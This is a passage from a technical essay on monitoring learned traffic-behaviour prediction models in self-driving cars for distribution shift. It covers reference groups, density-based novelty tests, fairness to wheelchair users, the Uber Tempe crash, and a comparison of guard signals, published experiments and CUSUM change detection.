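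The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, which is not true of real trips. Sinha and colleagues note that a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip, while its training data mix many. Rain or a football match could make every driver it meets on one trip less patient. Suppose the 40 encounters come from four trips of ten, and outcomes within a trip have a correlation of 0.1. The standard deviation then grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), to about 3.5, and 20 refusals lie only 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. A guard's assessment of a city should therefore use encounters from several trips.

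### Choosing the reference group

The 20% comes from a reference group, which is the set of home encounters with which the guard compares a new one. The group could cover a whole country, a city or a district, and the developer can divide it further by hour or type of vehicle.

A group that is too broad can hide a shift. Suppose that in another city the car makes three quarters of its merges in suburbs, where 10% of drivers refuse, and the rest in the centre, where 50% refuse. The overall rate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.20, the same as the home rate. A guard that pools the whole city would detect no shift, although the model overestimates refusals in the suburbs and badly underestimates them in the centre.

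Narrow groups cause the opposite error, because almost every road user then belongs to a group with no history and counts as new. Twenty districts, 24 hours and five vehicle types make 2,400 combinations, so a developer with 1,000 recorded encounters has fewer than one per combination. Narrow groups also produce more false alarms. If a guard checks 20 districts separately and raises an alarm at five refusals in ten, there is about a 49% chance of at least one false alarm, even if every district matches the home data.

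One compromise is to supplement a small group's data with data from a larger group. If the home average is 20%, the guard can add 20 encounters, four of them refusals, to each district's own count. A district with three refusals in its first five encounters then gets an estimate of (3 + 4) / (5 + 20) = 28%, instead of the raw 60%. The added encounters affect the estimate less as local ones accumulate. The developer chooses the number 20 by judging how much districts usually differ, and can base that judgement partly on recordings from several home districts.

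National borders are a poor default for grouping road users. The nuPlan results showed a large loss between Boston and Pittsburgh, two cities in the same country. In the crossing experiment in Saarbrücken and Tokyo, grouping pedestrians by behaviour improved predictions of gaps and paths more than grouping them by country. A developer should start with factors that change what people do at a merge or a crossing, such as traffic density and road type, and then divide by geography where the remaining differences are large and the data can support it.

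### When the home data already mix populations

Training data often come from several places. Suppose half the recordings come from city A, where 10% of drivers refuse, and half from city B, where 30% refuse. The pooled rate is 20%, which describes neither city. In 160 encounters in city B, the guard would count about 48 refusals, while the pooled rate predicts 32. That is more than three standard deviations above the prediction, even though city B supplied half of the training data.

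Whether this alarm is false depends on the model. If the model cannot distinguish the cities, it predicts a yielding probability of 0.8 in both and is wrong by ten percentage points in each, so the alarm is correct. If the model receives the city as an input, or can infer it from how drivers have behaved in the last few minutes, it can predict 0.7 in city B, and the alarm is false. The guard should compare each outcome with the probability the model gave for that encounter. An overall home average is a safe reference only for a model that predicts the same value everywhere.

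A mixed training set also changes what counts as foreign. Twenty refusals in 40 encounters is 4.7 standard deviations above the number expected from the pooled rate, but only 2.8 above the number expected from city B's rate. A developer could have the guard raise an alarm only when the new data fit none of the home cities. That makes sense only if the model can behave as it would in the closest matching city. Otherwise, a match in the home data is no evidence that the model's predictions are right.

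### Why a probability density is not a neutral test

Tests for improbable inputs have a deeper problem that better data do not solve. For a continuous quantity such as a gap in traffic, the probability of any exact value is zero, so the guard uses probability density, which is probability per unit of measurement. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the ranking of observations by density depends on how the quantity is measured.

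Take two gaps between cars, one of 2 seconds and one of 10. Suppose the home data give them densities of 0.20 and 0.05 per second. A guard with a threshold of 0.1 flags the 10-second gap. Now an engineer stores the logarithm of the gap instead, which is common practice for quantities that vary widely. When an invertible function *f* converts a measurement *t* into new units, the density changes to

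p_new(f(t)) = p(t) / |f′(t)|

For the natural logarithm, f′(t) = 1/t, so each density is multiplied by *t*. The densities become 0.40 and 0.50, and the 2-second gap now has the lower density. With a threshold of 0.45, the guard flags that gap and passes the other, even though the traffic and the data have not changed.

Le Lan and Dinh assume continuous inputs, a density above zero everywhere, an invertible change of coordinates and a perfect model of the home distribution. Under somewhat stronger conditions, a suitable change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, so a density threshold cannot separate any observations. In one dimension, this means replacing each value with its percentile. The same transformation also makes the typicality test fail. This test is a refinement that checks whether the log-density of an observation, or the average over a batch, is close to the average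 for the home data.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument also relies on the principle that, with unlimited data, whether an observation counts as an outlier should not depend on how engineers represent it. A developer can reject this principle and defend a particular choice of coordinates. This may be right for a guard, provided the developer has a reason for the choice, such as that equal steps on the chosen scale represent roughly equal changes in risk. Le Lan and Dinh also recommend making such prior knowledge explicit.

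The theorem does not apply to counts, because "yield" and "refuse" are discrete outcomes whose probabilities do not depend on the units of measurement. The developer still has to define "encounter" and "refusal", and a different definition gives a different rate.

Left-hand traffic also shows that a guard's verdict depends on how the data are represented. A guard with home data from Germany will treat a car driving on the left in Japan like a wrong-way driver. If the engineer mirrors the Japanese recordings before the comparison, the same car counts as ordinary. The verdict changes because the engineer mirrors only the new recordings, knowing that the two countries' road rules are roughly mirror images. The theorem does not explain this change, because a reflection neither stretches nor squeezes the coordinates and so leaves densities unchanged. The engineer also has to mirror the learned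 model's input, or the guard will let the model run on traffic unlike its training data.

### Why no guard can catch everything

No guard can beat chance against every possible alternative, whatever coordinates it uses. Suppose a guard flags a certain set of observations, and 3% of home observations fall in that set. In another place, every observation could fall outside the set. The guard would then never raise an alarm there, and raising alarms at random 3% of the time would do better.

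Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved a result of this kind in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). Their proof depends on the assumption that nothing restricts which alternatives may occur. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) find that a program cannot learn a good detector from examples in some settings, including some where home and foreign data overlap, but can in others where more is known about the alternatives. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) studies the same question.

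In traffic, the behavior of familiar and unfamiliar road users usually overlaps. Drivers in both cities of the merging example sometimes yield and sometimes refuse, so even the best test on a single encounter is poor at telling the cities apart. Flagging every refusal catches half of the encounters in the new city but also raises a false alarm in a fifth of those in the home city.

If encounters are independent, a guard that pools observations will eventually detect any fixed difference between a new city's refusal rate and 20%. But no single number of encounters is enough for every city, because the rate could be arbitrarily close to 20%. Counting refusals also won't detect other changes, however long it continues. For example, it would miss pedestrians crossing between queuing cars in a city where drivers yield exactly as often as at home.

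Guards may still be useful despite these theorems, because real cities are not chosen to defeat a guard. In practice, the theorems mean that a developer has to write down which changes the guard should detect, such as less yielding, shorter accepted gaps and more crossing away from junctions, and how large a change matters. The vehicle's ordinary collision avoidance has to handle anything not on the list.

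### People who are rare everywhere

Some people are uncommon in every city, so comparing cities does not protect them. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for a US disability rights organisation, recounts a test of a driving model on images of a woman who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the junction, where it would have hit her. Moura presents the story as anecdotal and takes it from a 2018 blog post by Jutta Treviranus, a specialist in inclusive design. An unsigned summary, 1Cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier* (2023), adds that later models, trained to recognise wheelchair users, would have run her over with greater confidence. Neither account gives the model's name or any test data, so the story illustrates a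 possible failure but cannot show how common it is.

Training a model on more recordings of wheelchair users who move forwards could teach it to expect forward motion from all of them. A wheelchair would then no longer be an improbable input, so a guard that checked only for unfamiliar objects would not switch the model off, even when a wheelchair user moved in another direction.

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is much better documented. A test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' statement that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report by the NTSB, the US transport safety board, the system normally predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its tracked movement. It gave pedestrians no explicit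 goal away from a crosswalk, but it could still use their speed and direction to predict that they would cross, if it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians.

Uber's system never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, discarding her tracking history each time the label changed. The missing goal was thus one of several causes. The NTSB also criticised a design that suppressed emergency braking for one second, and Uber's poor oversight of the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

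Uber already knew that people sometimes cross away from crosswalks. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally, and operator training covered them. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk. A guard whose reference data came from those drives might well have classed such a pedestrian as familiar, because the fleet had met them even though the prediction system's assumptions did not account for them. A developer should therefore check a guard's reference data against what the model can predict.

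Averages can hide failures of this kind. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and a model mispredicts 60% of wheelchair users but only 2% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 2.06%, almost the same as if it mispredicted 2% of both groups. Sinha and colleagues describe the same effect in a household robot whose engineers maximise its average performance over ten tasks. The robot may become bad at sweeping because gains in loading dishwashers outweigh the loss, which makes it a poor machine for people who mostly want it to sweep. The researchers recommend training for consistent performance across groups. A guard's performance also needs to be measured separately for each group, but the guard would have to observe about 40,000 pedestrians to encounter 40 wheelchair users, so developers have to test for these cases before deployment.

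A guard that flags every unusual person is unfair in a different way. Suppose it switches to the fallback whenever it detects a wheelchair, and a typical trip passes 100 pedestrians. If one in 1,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair, about 10% of trips trigger the fallback. Near a hospital or a care home, where it might be one in 50, about 87% do. An operator that chose its service area based on the number of alarms would withdraw from the places where many disabled people live or need to go, though Moura notes that automated vehicles could greatly improve their access to transport.

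The two risks differ in kind, since ignoring a person can kill them and withdrawing a service cannot. That justifies caution in each encounter, but not withdrawing the service from the district. The guard can stop using the learned prediction for anyone it does not fit, allow for that person moving in any direction, and keep using the model for everyone else. The operator can record how often this happens and treat a high count as a reason to improve the model for that group.

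Better data are part of the remedy, but Moura warns that disabled people already face too much surveillance, that detailed records could expose them to discrimination, and that synthetic data should not replace real inclusion. Moura also objects to the label "edge case" when it excuses designers from considering disabled people equally. A guard's designers can invite the same mistake by using the word "outlier", which describes how often a kind of person appears in the recordings, not how much protection that person is due.

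## Choosing the signal that the guard watches

To judge whether the learned model still fits, a guard needs a score that it can compute while the car is driving. Engineers mostly use one of four kinds: how unfamiliar the input looks, how much several models disagree, how unreliable a separate classifier rates the prediction, or how far people's actions depart from the prediction. The guard can compute the first three before anybody reacts to the car and the fourth only afterward, but only the fourth can reliably detect drivers who behave differently in a scene that looks familiar.

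*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) includes an early comparison of all four on recorded traffic. This section uses the paper's versions as examples, then gives its results.

### Novelty of the input

A novelty score measures how far the situation *x* lies from the home data. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the list of numbers *z* that a neural network computes from *x* just before its final output:

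s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of these lists over the home data and Σ is their covariance, which measures how much they vary and in which directions. If each list contains only one number, the score is the square of that number's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Other versions fit a probability density to the home data. Sun and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates motion histories and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They then used the second network as the guard.

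A score computed only from the inputs cannot detect a pure behaviour shift, because such a shift leaves the input distribution p(x) unchanged. Pooling thousands of encounters does not help if the pooled inputs still follow the same distribution.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a version of this result for models that rank company shares, and also tests it on images. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case that should raise an alarm scores higher than a randomly chosen case that should not, so 0.5 is chance. Scores pooled over 10,000 images reached an AUROC of 0.955 when the images were corrupt, but exactly 0.500 when Sanderink changed only the labels.

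Researchers who study data streams call a behaviour shift "real drift" and an input shift "virtual drift", as *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) explains. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a detector without outcome data cannot find real drift on its own. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested an input-only detector on artificial streams. The detector found an input shift within 1,000 samples but missed every change that affected only the link between inputs and outcomes.

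In traffic, a guard can partly get around the limit because *x* usually includes the last few seconds of movement. Drivers who don't intend to yield may speed up before the car signals, and a city where fewer people yield may have more hard braking. A novelty score could detect these signs.

Novelty scores can also miss input shifts. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a distance between network features shows whether the network's representation of an input is unusual, not whether the input comes from a different source. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task had not required the features that separate dogs from cats. A path predictor could similarly discard the features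 that distinguish an auto-rickshaw from a slow car, which matters if the rickshaw turns more sharply than a car can.

A model that fits the home data better does not necessarily detect foreign data better. In an example from Li and colleagues, home values follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the home data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92. Knowing the direction of the likely change helps more here than a perfect model of the home data, so a developer who worries that drivers will yield less should count refusals to yield specifically.

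### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of models that make the same prediction independently. Sun and colleagues trained five networks with the same structure on the same data, varying only the starting values and the order of the examples. Each network's most probable path ends at a position (x_j, y_j), and the score is the larger of two variances:

s = max(variance of x₁, …, x₅; variance of y₁, …, y₅)

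The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where the data leave gaps, because each network fills those gaps differently.

Agreement among the models means only that the home data determine their answer, which may still be wrong elsewhere. In the merging example, suppose five one-parameter models each learn from a random resample of the 1,000 home encounters. Their estimates of the yielding probability spread around 0.80 with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The spread is exactly the same in the new city, where all five are wrong by about 30 points. With 100,000 home encounters, the spread would shrink to about 0.13 points, but the error in the new city would still be about 30 points.

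Li and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. Disagreement of this kind measures uncertainty about the model's parameters, which vanishes as home data accumulate, even though the model can still encounter foreign data. In their image experiment, a method that tracks this uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar classes as they added training data. They tested images and text, not driving, but their argument does not depend on the kind of data. This weakness is a problem for driving companies because their home datasets keep growing.

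### A classifier that judges the prediction

A third approach trains a separate network to classify predictions as good or bad. Sun and colleagues ran their predictor on its own training data and labelled a prediction bad if its average displacement error was more than two standard deviations above the mean. They trained the classifier to predict these labels from the scene, the recent motion and the predicted path. On the road, the classifier does not require the actual path as input, so it can reject a prediction before the planner uses it.

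This signal is closer to what a guard needs, because it concerns the prediction's quality rather than how unusual the scene is. But the classifier learned from home data what a bad prediction looks like. At home, a prediction that another driver will yield looks ordinary and is right four times in five. The classifier therefore also passes that prediction in the new city, where it is right only half the time. The proof about novelty scores applies here too, because the predicted path is computed from *x*.

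### The gap between prediction and outcome

The remaining approach waits to see what people do. Sun and colleagues compare a prediction made at time *t* with the path observed over the next *m* steps, and switch to the fallback if

P(observed path from t to t + m, given the prediction) < τ

where τ is a threshold. For a model that outputs a single path, they replace the probability with a quantity that falls as the distance between the two paths grows. Because this score uses *y*, it can detect a behaviour shift in a familiar scene. (A 2026 variant by De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, in *Forecasting the Past*, avoids the wait by forecasting the second half of an already observed path from the first.)

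The gap also grows under an input shift, if the model predicts poorly in situations it rarely saw. Oda found that detectors that monitor errors raised alarms on streams where only the inputs had changed. Identifying the cause may not be necessary for a guard that only determines whether to trust the model, but engineers need to know it to repair the model. If the training data included too few motorcycles, they need more recordings of motorcycles, but if the model learned the wrong driving habits, they need new recordings of what drivers do in familiar situations.

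Oda's method separates the two by training a pair of classifiers to tell recent observations from reference ones. One sees only *x*, and the other sees both *x* and *y*. If knowing what the driver did helps the second classifier, behaviour has shifted. With *Z* standing for the source of an observation (home or recent), the total difference splits into

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y given X)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures input shift and the second behaviour shift. In the merging example, the first is zero and the second is about 0.05, out of a possible 0.69, so each encounter reveals little.

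In 40 runs on artificial data, the method raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of every change correctly. It needed 500 to 1,650 observations to do so, which is many merges for one car but manageable for a fleet. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 observations, it detected behaviour shifts exactly 1,000 observations later.

### Three shifts in one dataset

Sun and colleagues tested the four signals on INTERACTION, a dataset of traffic recorded in several countries. They cut it into segments of 40 time steps, with 10 steps of history and 30 to predict. Their learned behaviour model was a recurrent neural network. The fallback was a planning-based predictor, which models drivers as minimising an objective function with terms for speed, smoothness, headway and distance from others, weighted using the same recordings. Both models received the vehicle's route,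 such as its exit from a roundabout.

The experiments introduced three kinds of shift:

- New exits: the models trained on 1,948 examples of vehicles leaving a roundabout by one lane, and the test included all exits.
- New maps: the models trained on 39,764 examples from all exits of that map, and the test used other maps.
- Noise: the models trained on all maps, and the test added random errors to the observed positions.

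The table gives average displacement errors in metres. The first column of figures is for home recordings that the models in the new-exits experiment had not trained on.

| Predictor | Home | New exits | New maps | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model only | 0.527 | 2.965 | 1.691 | 7.086 |
| Planning-based fallback only | 0.721 | 0.80 | 1.063 | 1.043 |
| Switch on ensemble disagreement | 0.546 | 1.270 | 0.937 | 2.269 |
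| Switch on GAN novelty score | 0.519 | 0.912 | not reported | 1.465 |
| Switch on classifier | 0.538 | 0.680 | 0.742 | 1.059 |
| Switch after 5 observed steps | 0.489 | 0.824 | 0.846 | 1.521 |
| Switch after 30 observed steps | 0.418 | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.902 |

The neural model was more accurate than the fallback in the setting it was trained on, but much less accurate under every shift. With new exits, it predicted sharp turns towards the one exit in its training data, or paths straight through obstacles. The fallback's error hardly changed in that experiment.

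Every switching method greatly reduced the neural model's error under shift. With new exits, however, only the classifier and the 30-step check did better than using the fallback all the time, while the ensemble, the GAN and the 5-step check did worse. Under noise, even the classifier only about equalled the fallback. In these experiments, the main reason to use a guard is therefore to keep the neural model's advantage in conditions like those it was trained on, where its error was about 20 centimetres lower than the fallback's.

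A guard's accuracy can also mislead, because it counts a missed error of ten metres the same as a missed error of one metre. In the experiments with new exits, the ensemble, the GAN and the classifier correctly judged 83%, 84.5% and 85% of the neural model's predictions, but their resulting errors differed much more, from 1.27 metres down to 0.68.

#### Why the signals did well or badly

The networks in the ensemble often produced the same wrong path. Many different rules could fit the training data, but Sun and colleagues suspect that the usual training procedure leads networks to learn similar rules, even from different starting points. They chose the simplest way of making the networks differ, so a more varied ensemble might have done better. The results also depended heavily on how they measured disagreement.

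The classifier's success surprised Sun and colleagues, since it had trained only on home data. It worked because the neural model sometimes failed at home too, for instance by predicting that a stopped vehicle would move. The classifier could learn general signs of a bad prediction from these failures, such as a path that leaves the road or fails to stop at a stop sign. The same signs appeared on new exits and maps. Sun and colleagues warn that the classifier could miss a wrong prediction that looks plausible.

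The 30-step check was right every time, but it used the entire path that the model was meant to predict. At the dataset's ten steps per second, the result came after three seconds, when the predicted period was already over. Shortening the wait to five steps, or half a second, cut the accuracy at home to 68% in the first experiment and 52% in the second. Sun and colleagues still recommend the check as a backup for faster methods. The three-second delay also matters little for detecting a population shift, because the guard has to wait for dozens of encounters anyway.

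Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were basic, that they removed the problem of guessing where a driver is heading, and that they did not test whether better predictions led to better driving. A more serious gap for a guard in a new country is that no experiment kept the situation fixed and changed what drivers did. The new exits and the noise changed the inputs, and the new maps changed the roads, perhaps along with some local habits. The classifier's good results are therefore not evidence that it would detect drivers yielding less often.

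### Checking the scene and the plan together

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) monitors learned planners by checking both their inputs and their outputs, because the two checks can catch different failures. It accepts a decision as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision looks certain.

The novelty part uses flow matching, which learns to move random points from a simple distribution until they are distributed like the home scenes. Running the movement backwards gives the likelihood of a new scene:

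log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ div u_t(z_t) dt

Here z₁ is the planner's internal encoding of the scene, z₀ is the starting point that leads to it, and p₀ is the simple distribution. The integral corrects for how much the movement from z₀ to z₁, with velocity u_t, stretches or squeezes space. REDOUBT combines the result with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths. A second part uses the planned path to estimate how likely the vehicle is to cause a collision or leave the road.

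The team tested REDOUBT on four planners in nuPlan. They treated the most common half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as out of distribution. In simulations where other vehicles react, REDOUBT's novelty part had an average AUROC of 0.82, against 0.76 for the best alternative. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes, it also accepts 61% of unfamiliar ones.

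The two parts together caught 90.5% of the situations that the team classed as potentially unsafe. That class includes every unfamiliar scene, even when nothing went wrong. Only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points came from familiar scenes, the cases that a novelty check alone would miss. The figure also doesn't measure false alarms, since a guard that always raised the alarm would catch 100%.

In these tests, "out of distribution" meant rare manoeuvres and places, such as crossing a drop-off area, not foreign drivers. Both parts of REDOUBT compute their scores before anyone responds to the plan. If the scene and the plan look normal, REDOUBT will therefore accept a merge that depends on a driver who is no longer likely to yield.

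### Counting only the errors that matter

A gap score does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. If the model predicts that another vehicle will go straight, the error is equally large whether that vehicle turns away from the self-driving car or into its path. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector that responds only to the dangerous errors.

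The detector relies on the planner's cost function, which gives higher values to worse situations, such as a short time to collision. It works in four steps:

1. The prediction model draws *M* possible futures for each road user.
2. The planner computes the cost of its plan in each of these futures, and the detector sorts the costs.
3. As time passes, the detector computes the cost of what actually happens.
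4. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as the (n + 1)-th largest predicted cost.

The developer chooses *M* and *n*. Suppose an anomaly is a cost in the worst 5% of the predicted distribution. With *M* = 59 samples and *n* = 0, the chance that no sample falls in the worst 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. This is also an upper limit on the probability of a false alarm, meaning an alarm at a cost outside the worst 5%. The calculation requires no traffic data, but it defines false alarms relative to the model's own predicted costs, and an unusual cost is not necessarily dangerous.

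Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving from nuPlan. They labelled harmful prediction failures by eye, without looking at the costs, and found them in 3.5% of the stretches. The detector's AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a plain likelihood score, which measures only how improbable a road user's movement was. Two existing tests for rising costs reached 0.932 and 0.912, so most of the gain over the likelihood score comes from watching costs rather than from this particular test.

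At its best setting, the detector missed 7.9% of the harmful failures and flagged 8.4% of the other stretches. Because harmful failures were rare, about seven in ten alarms would still have been false. On ordinary, collision-free recordings of human drivers, the detector flagged 5% to 6% of stretches, while the likelihood score flagged 58.5%. A guard that used plain likelihood at that threshold would keep the system in its fallback most of the time.

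Because the detector uses outcomes, it can respond to behaviour shift, though only weakly in any one encounter. In the merging example, the model gives a refusal a probability of 20%. Suppose refusals are the outcomes with the highest costs, and the model is wrong only about how often they happen. A quarter of refusals then fall in the worst 5% of predicted costs, so the detector flags 5% of encounters at home and 12.5% in the new city. One alarm is poor evidence about a city, but alarms are 2.5 times as frequent in the new one. As future work, Farid and colleagues suggest requiring several anomalies before raising an alarm.

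*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) later tested the approach by pairing a prediction model trained on nuScenes with simulated drivers who behaved differently from those in the dataset. The cost-based score flagged every interaction, probably because the predicted costs were wrong throughout. The paper instead proposes regret, which measures how much better the vehicle could have done with hindsight. Regret also identified only 35% of the scenes that average displacement error picked out.

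A guard can use a score that flags everything, because a jump from one alarm in 20 encounters to an alarm in every encounter is a clear sign that the model does not fit these drivers. The same score is useless to an engineer who wants to find the worst moments in a log.

### Measures of surprise

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper by researchers at Waymo, describes four ways to score a single unexpected action. It treats the output of a learned prediction model as an observer's expectations. Two of the measures compare an earlier prediction with what happened, and the other two compare it with a later prediction about the same future moment.

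The table applies all four to the merging example. The earlier prediction *P* assigns a probability of 0.8 to yielding. After a moment's observation, the later prediction *P′* assigns 0.98 to yielding if the driver slows down, or 0.90 to refusal if the driver holds speed. The *P′* values are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Formula | Driver yields | Driver refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
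| Surprisal | −log P(x) | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Residual Information | log(max P / P(x)) | 0 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian surprise | Σ P′(x) log(P′(x) / P(x)) | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Antithesis | The same sum, only over outcomes that were unexpected and have become more likely | 0 | 1.35 |

Surprisal is the standard measure of how unexpected an outcome is, but it is above zero even when the most likely outcome occurs. For a continuous quantity such as position, it also requires dividing the road into bins, and it grows without limit as the bins shrink. Residual Information avoids both problems by comparing the outcome with the most likely one. Like a density threshold, it still depends on the choice of coordinates.

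Bayesian surprise and Antithesis can react sooner because hard braking changes the prediction of where a vehicle will be before it changes the vehicle's current position by much. Bayesian surprise also responds to unremarkable events, such as a driver with a flashing indicator finally changing lane. The Waymo team designed Antithesis not to respond to such cases.

They demonstrated the measures on two real events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn, using earlier predictions that were one or two seconds old. With older predictions, the Antithesis peaks were higher and began earlier. Because both events were chosen for being surprising, they cannot show how often the measures would raise false alarms. The researchers also leave open how to filter out irrelevant surprises, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road. A cost function like the one Farid and colleagues use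 could do that.

In the trade magazine interview *Waymo*, James (2023) quotes Dinparastdjadid as saying that the measures can be used both in development and on board the vehicle. Neither the interview nor the paper describes using them to switch off a prediction model.

Surprise, like raw error, is also high where drivers are merely unpredictable, so to use it for that purpose, a guard has to subtract the average surprise that the model predicts. At home, Residual Information averages 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.28 per encounter. In the new city it averages 0.5 × 1.39 = 0.69, but the model still predicts 80% yielding, and therefore an average of 0.28. The excess of 0.42 signals the mismatch. Deciding when an accumulated excess is large enough for an alarm is a separate problem of change detection.

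The excess can also be negative. If 95% of drivers yield in some city, the average falls to 0.07 and the model is wrong in the other direction. A guard that triggers only on high scores will not trigger here, and the car will merge more cautiously than it needs to.

### Matching the signal to the shift

For a service entering a new city, the main signal should be the gap between prediction and outcome, pooled over encounters that affect the car's plan. The classifier is a useful addition because it can stop an absurd prediction immediately, which no score based on outcomes can do. The delays in the table are the time until a score is available or, for pooled scores, until it is informative about a population.

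| Score | What it sees | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input novelty | Unfamiliar roads, vehicles and movements | Changed behaviour in a familiar scene; features the network ignores | None |
| Ensemble disagreement | Inputs for which the home data leave the answer open | Errors that all the models share | None |
| Classifier of predictions | Implausible predictions, such as a path off the road | Wrong predictions that look plausible | None |
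| REDOUBT | Rare types of scene and risky plans | Changed behaviour when scene and plan look normal | None |
| Prediction gap, one encounter | Large errors from any cause | A change in how often people do something ordinary | About 0.5 to 3 seconds |
| Prediction gap, pooled | Behaviour shift, and input shift that causes errors | Whether the errors do any harm | Dozens of encounters or more |
| Cost compared with predicted costs | Errors that make the vehicle's plan worse | Errors that make the car needlessly cautious | Seconds for one event; many encounters for a city |
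| Surprise | Unexpected actions, sometimes before they are complete | Drivers who do the expected thing more often than predicted | About a second for one event; many encounters for a city |

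## Setting the alarm threshold and working out the delay

A threshold on single frames raises too many false alarms because a car produces so many frames. At ten frames a second, a guard computes 36,000 scores an hour. If it raises an alarm at any score in the top 1% of the home data, it will produce 360 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving at home. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the alarms would come in bursts, but the total would be the same.

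Raising the threshold to limit false alarms can make the guard very slow to detect a shift. Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm in 100 hours, which is 3.6 million frames. If home scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the threshold has to be five standard deviations above their mean. In a new city where the mean score is one standard deviation higher, a frame's score would cross the threshold only about once every 50 minutes. A guard that added up scores across frames could detect the same shift in about three seconds, with the same rate of false alarms.

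### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and the detector should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it. The standard solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection.

In the merging example, 20% of drivers refuse to yield at home and 50% refuse in the new city. Each encounter is evidence for one rate or the other, and the natural measure of that evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

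- a refusal adds ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.916
- a yield adds ln(0.5 / 0.8) = −0.470

If the guard knew that the shift, if any, had happened at encounter *k*, it would add up these values from *k* onwards and raise an alarm when the total was high enough. It does not know *k*, so it uses whichever starting point gives the highest total, or zero if every total is negative. The best starting point after a new encounter is either the old one or a fresh start, so the guard does not need to store the history. It keeps a single number *W* and updates it with the latest value ℓ:

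W_new = max(0, W_old + ℓ)

If the sum *W* starts at zero, the sequence yield, refuse, refuse, yield, refuse takes it to 0, 0.92, 1.83, 1.36 and 2.28. The guard raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

At home the sum tends to fall, because the average step is 0.2 × 0.916 − 0.8 × 0.470 = −0.193. In the new city the average step is 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = +0.223. Without the floor at zero, 1,000 encounters at home would take the sum to about −193, and it would then need about 860 encounters in the new city to return to zero.

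### From a threshold to a delay

The operator must first decide how often false alarms may occur. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when nothing is known about the timing of the change. Engineers therefore use the mean time to a false alarm while the home distribution still holds.

If the home rate still holds, a sum that starts at any given encounter has a probability of at most e^(−b) of ever reaching the threshold *b*. The guard therefore averages at least e^b encounters before a false alarm. For an average of at least 10,000 encounters, an operator can set *b* to ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21.

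After the shift, the sum climbs by 0.223 per encounter on average, so it takes about 9.21 / 0.223 = 41 encounters to reach the threshold of 9.21. The standard deviation is about 20 encounters, so some cars would need more than 60. The quickest possible alarm, starting from a sum of zero, takes 11 refusals in a row.

The average step after the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the home one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in generated text, explains why no method can detect the shift much faster. A detector needs ln γ units of evidence to keep false alarms γ observations apart, and each observation adds only the divergence on average. This lower limit on the delay holds when γ is large. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) describes an exact result, that CUSUM has the smallest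 worst-case average delay among all rules with the same minimum average time between false alarms. The worst case is a history that leaves the sum at zero when the change comes.

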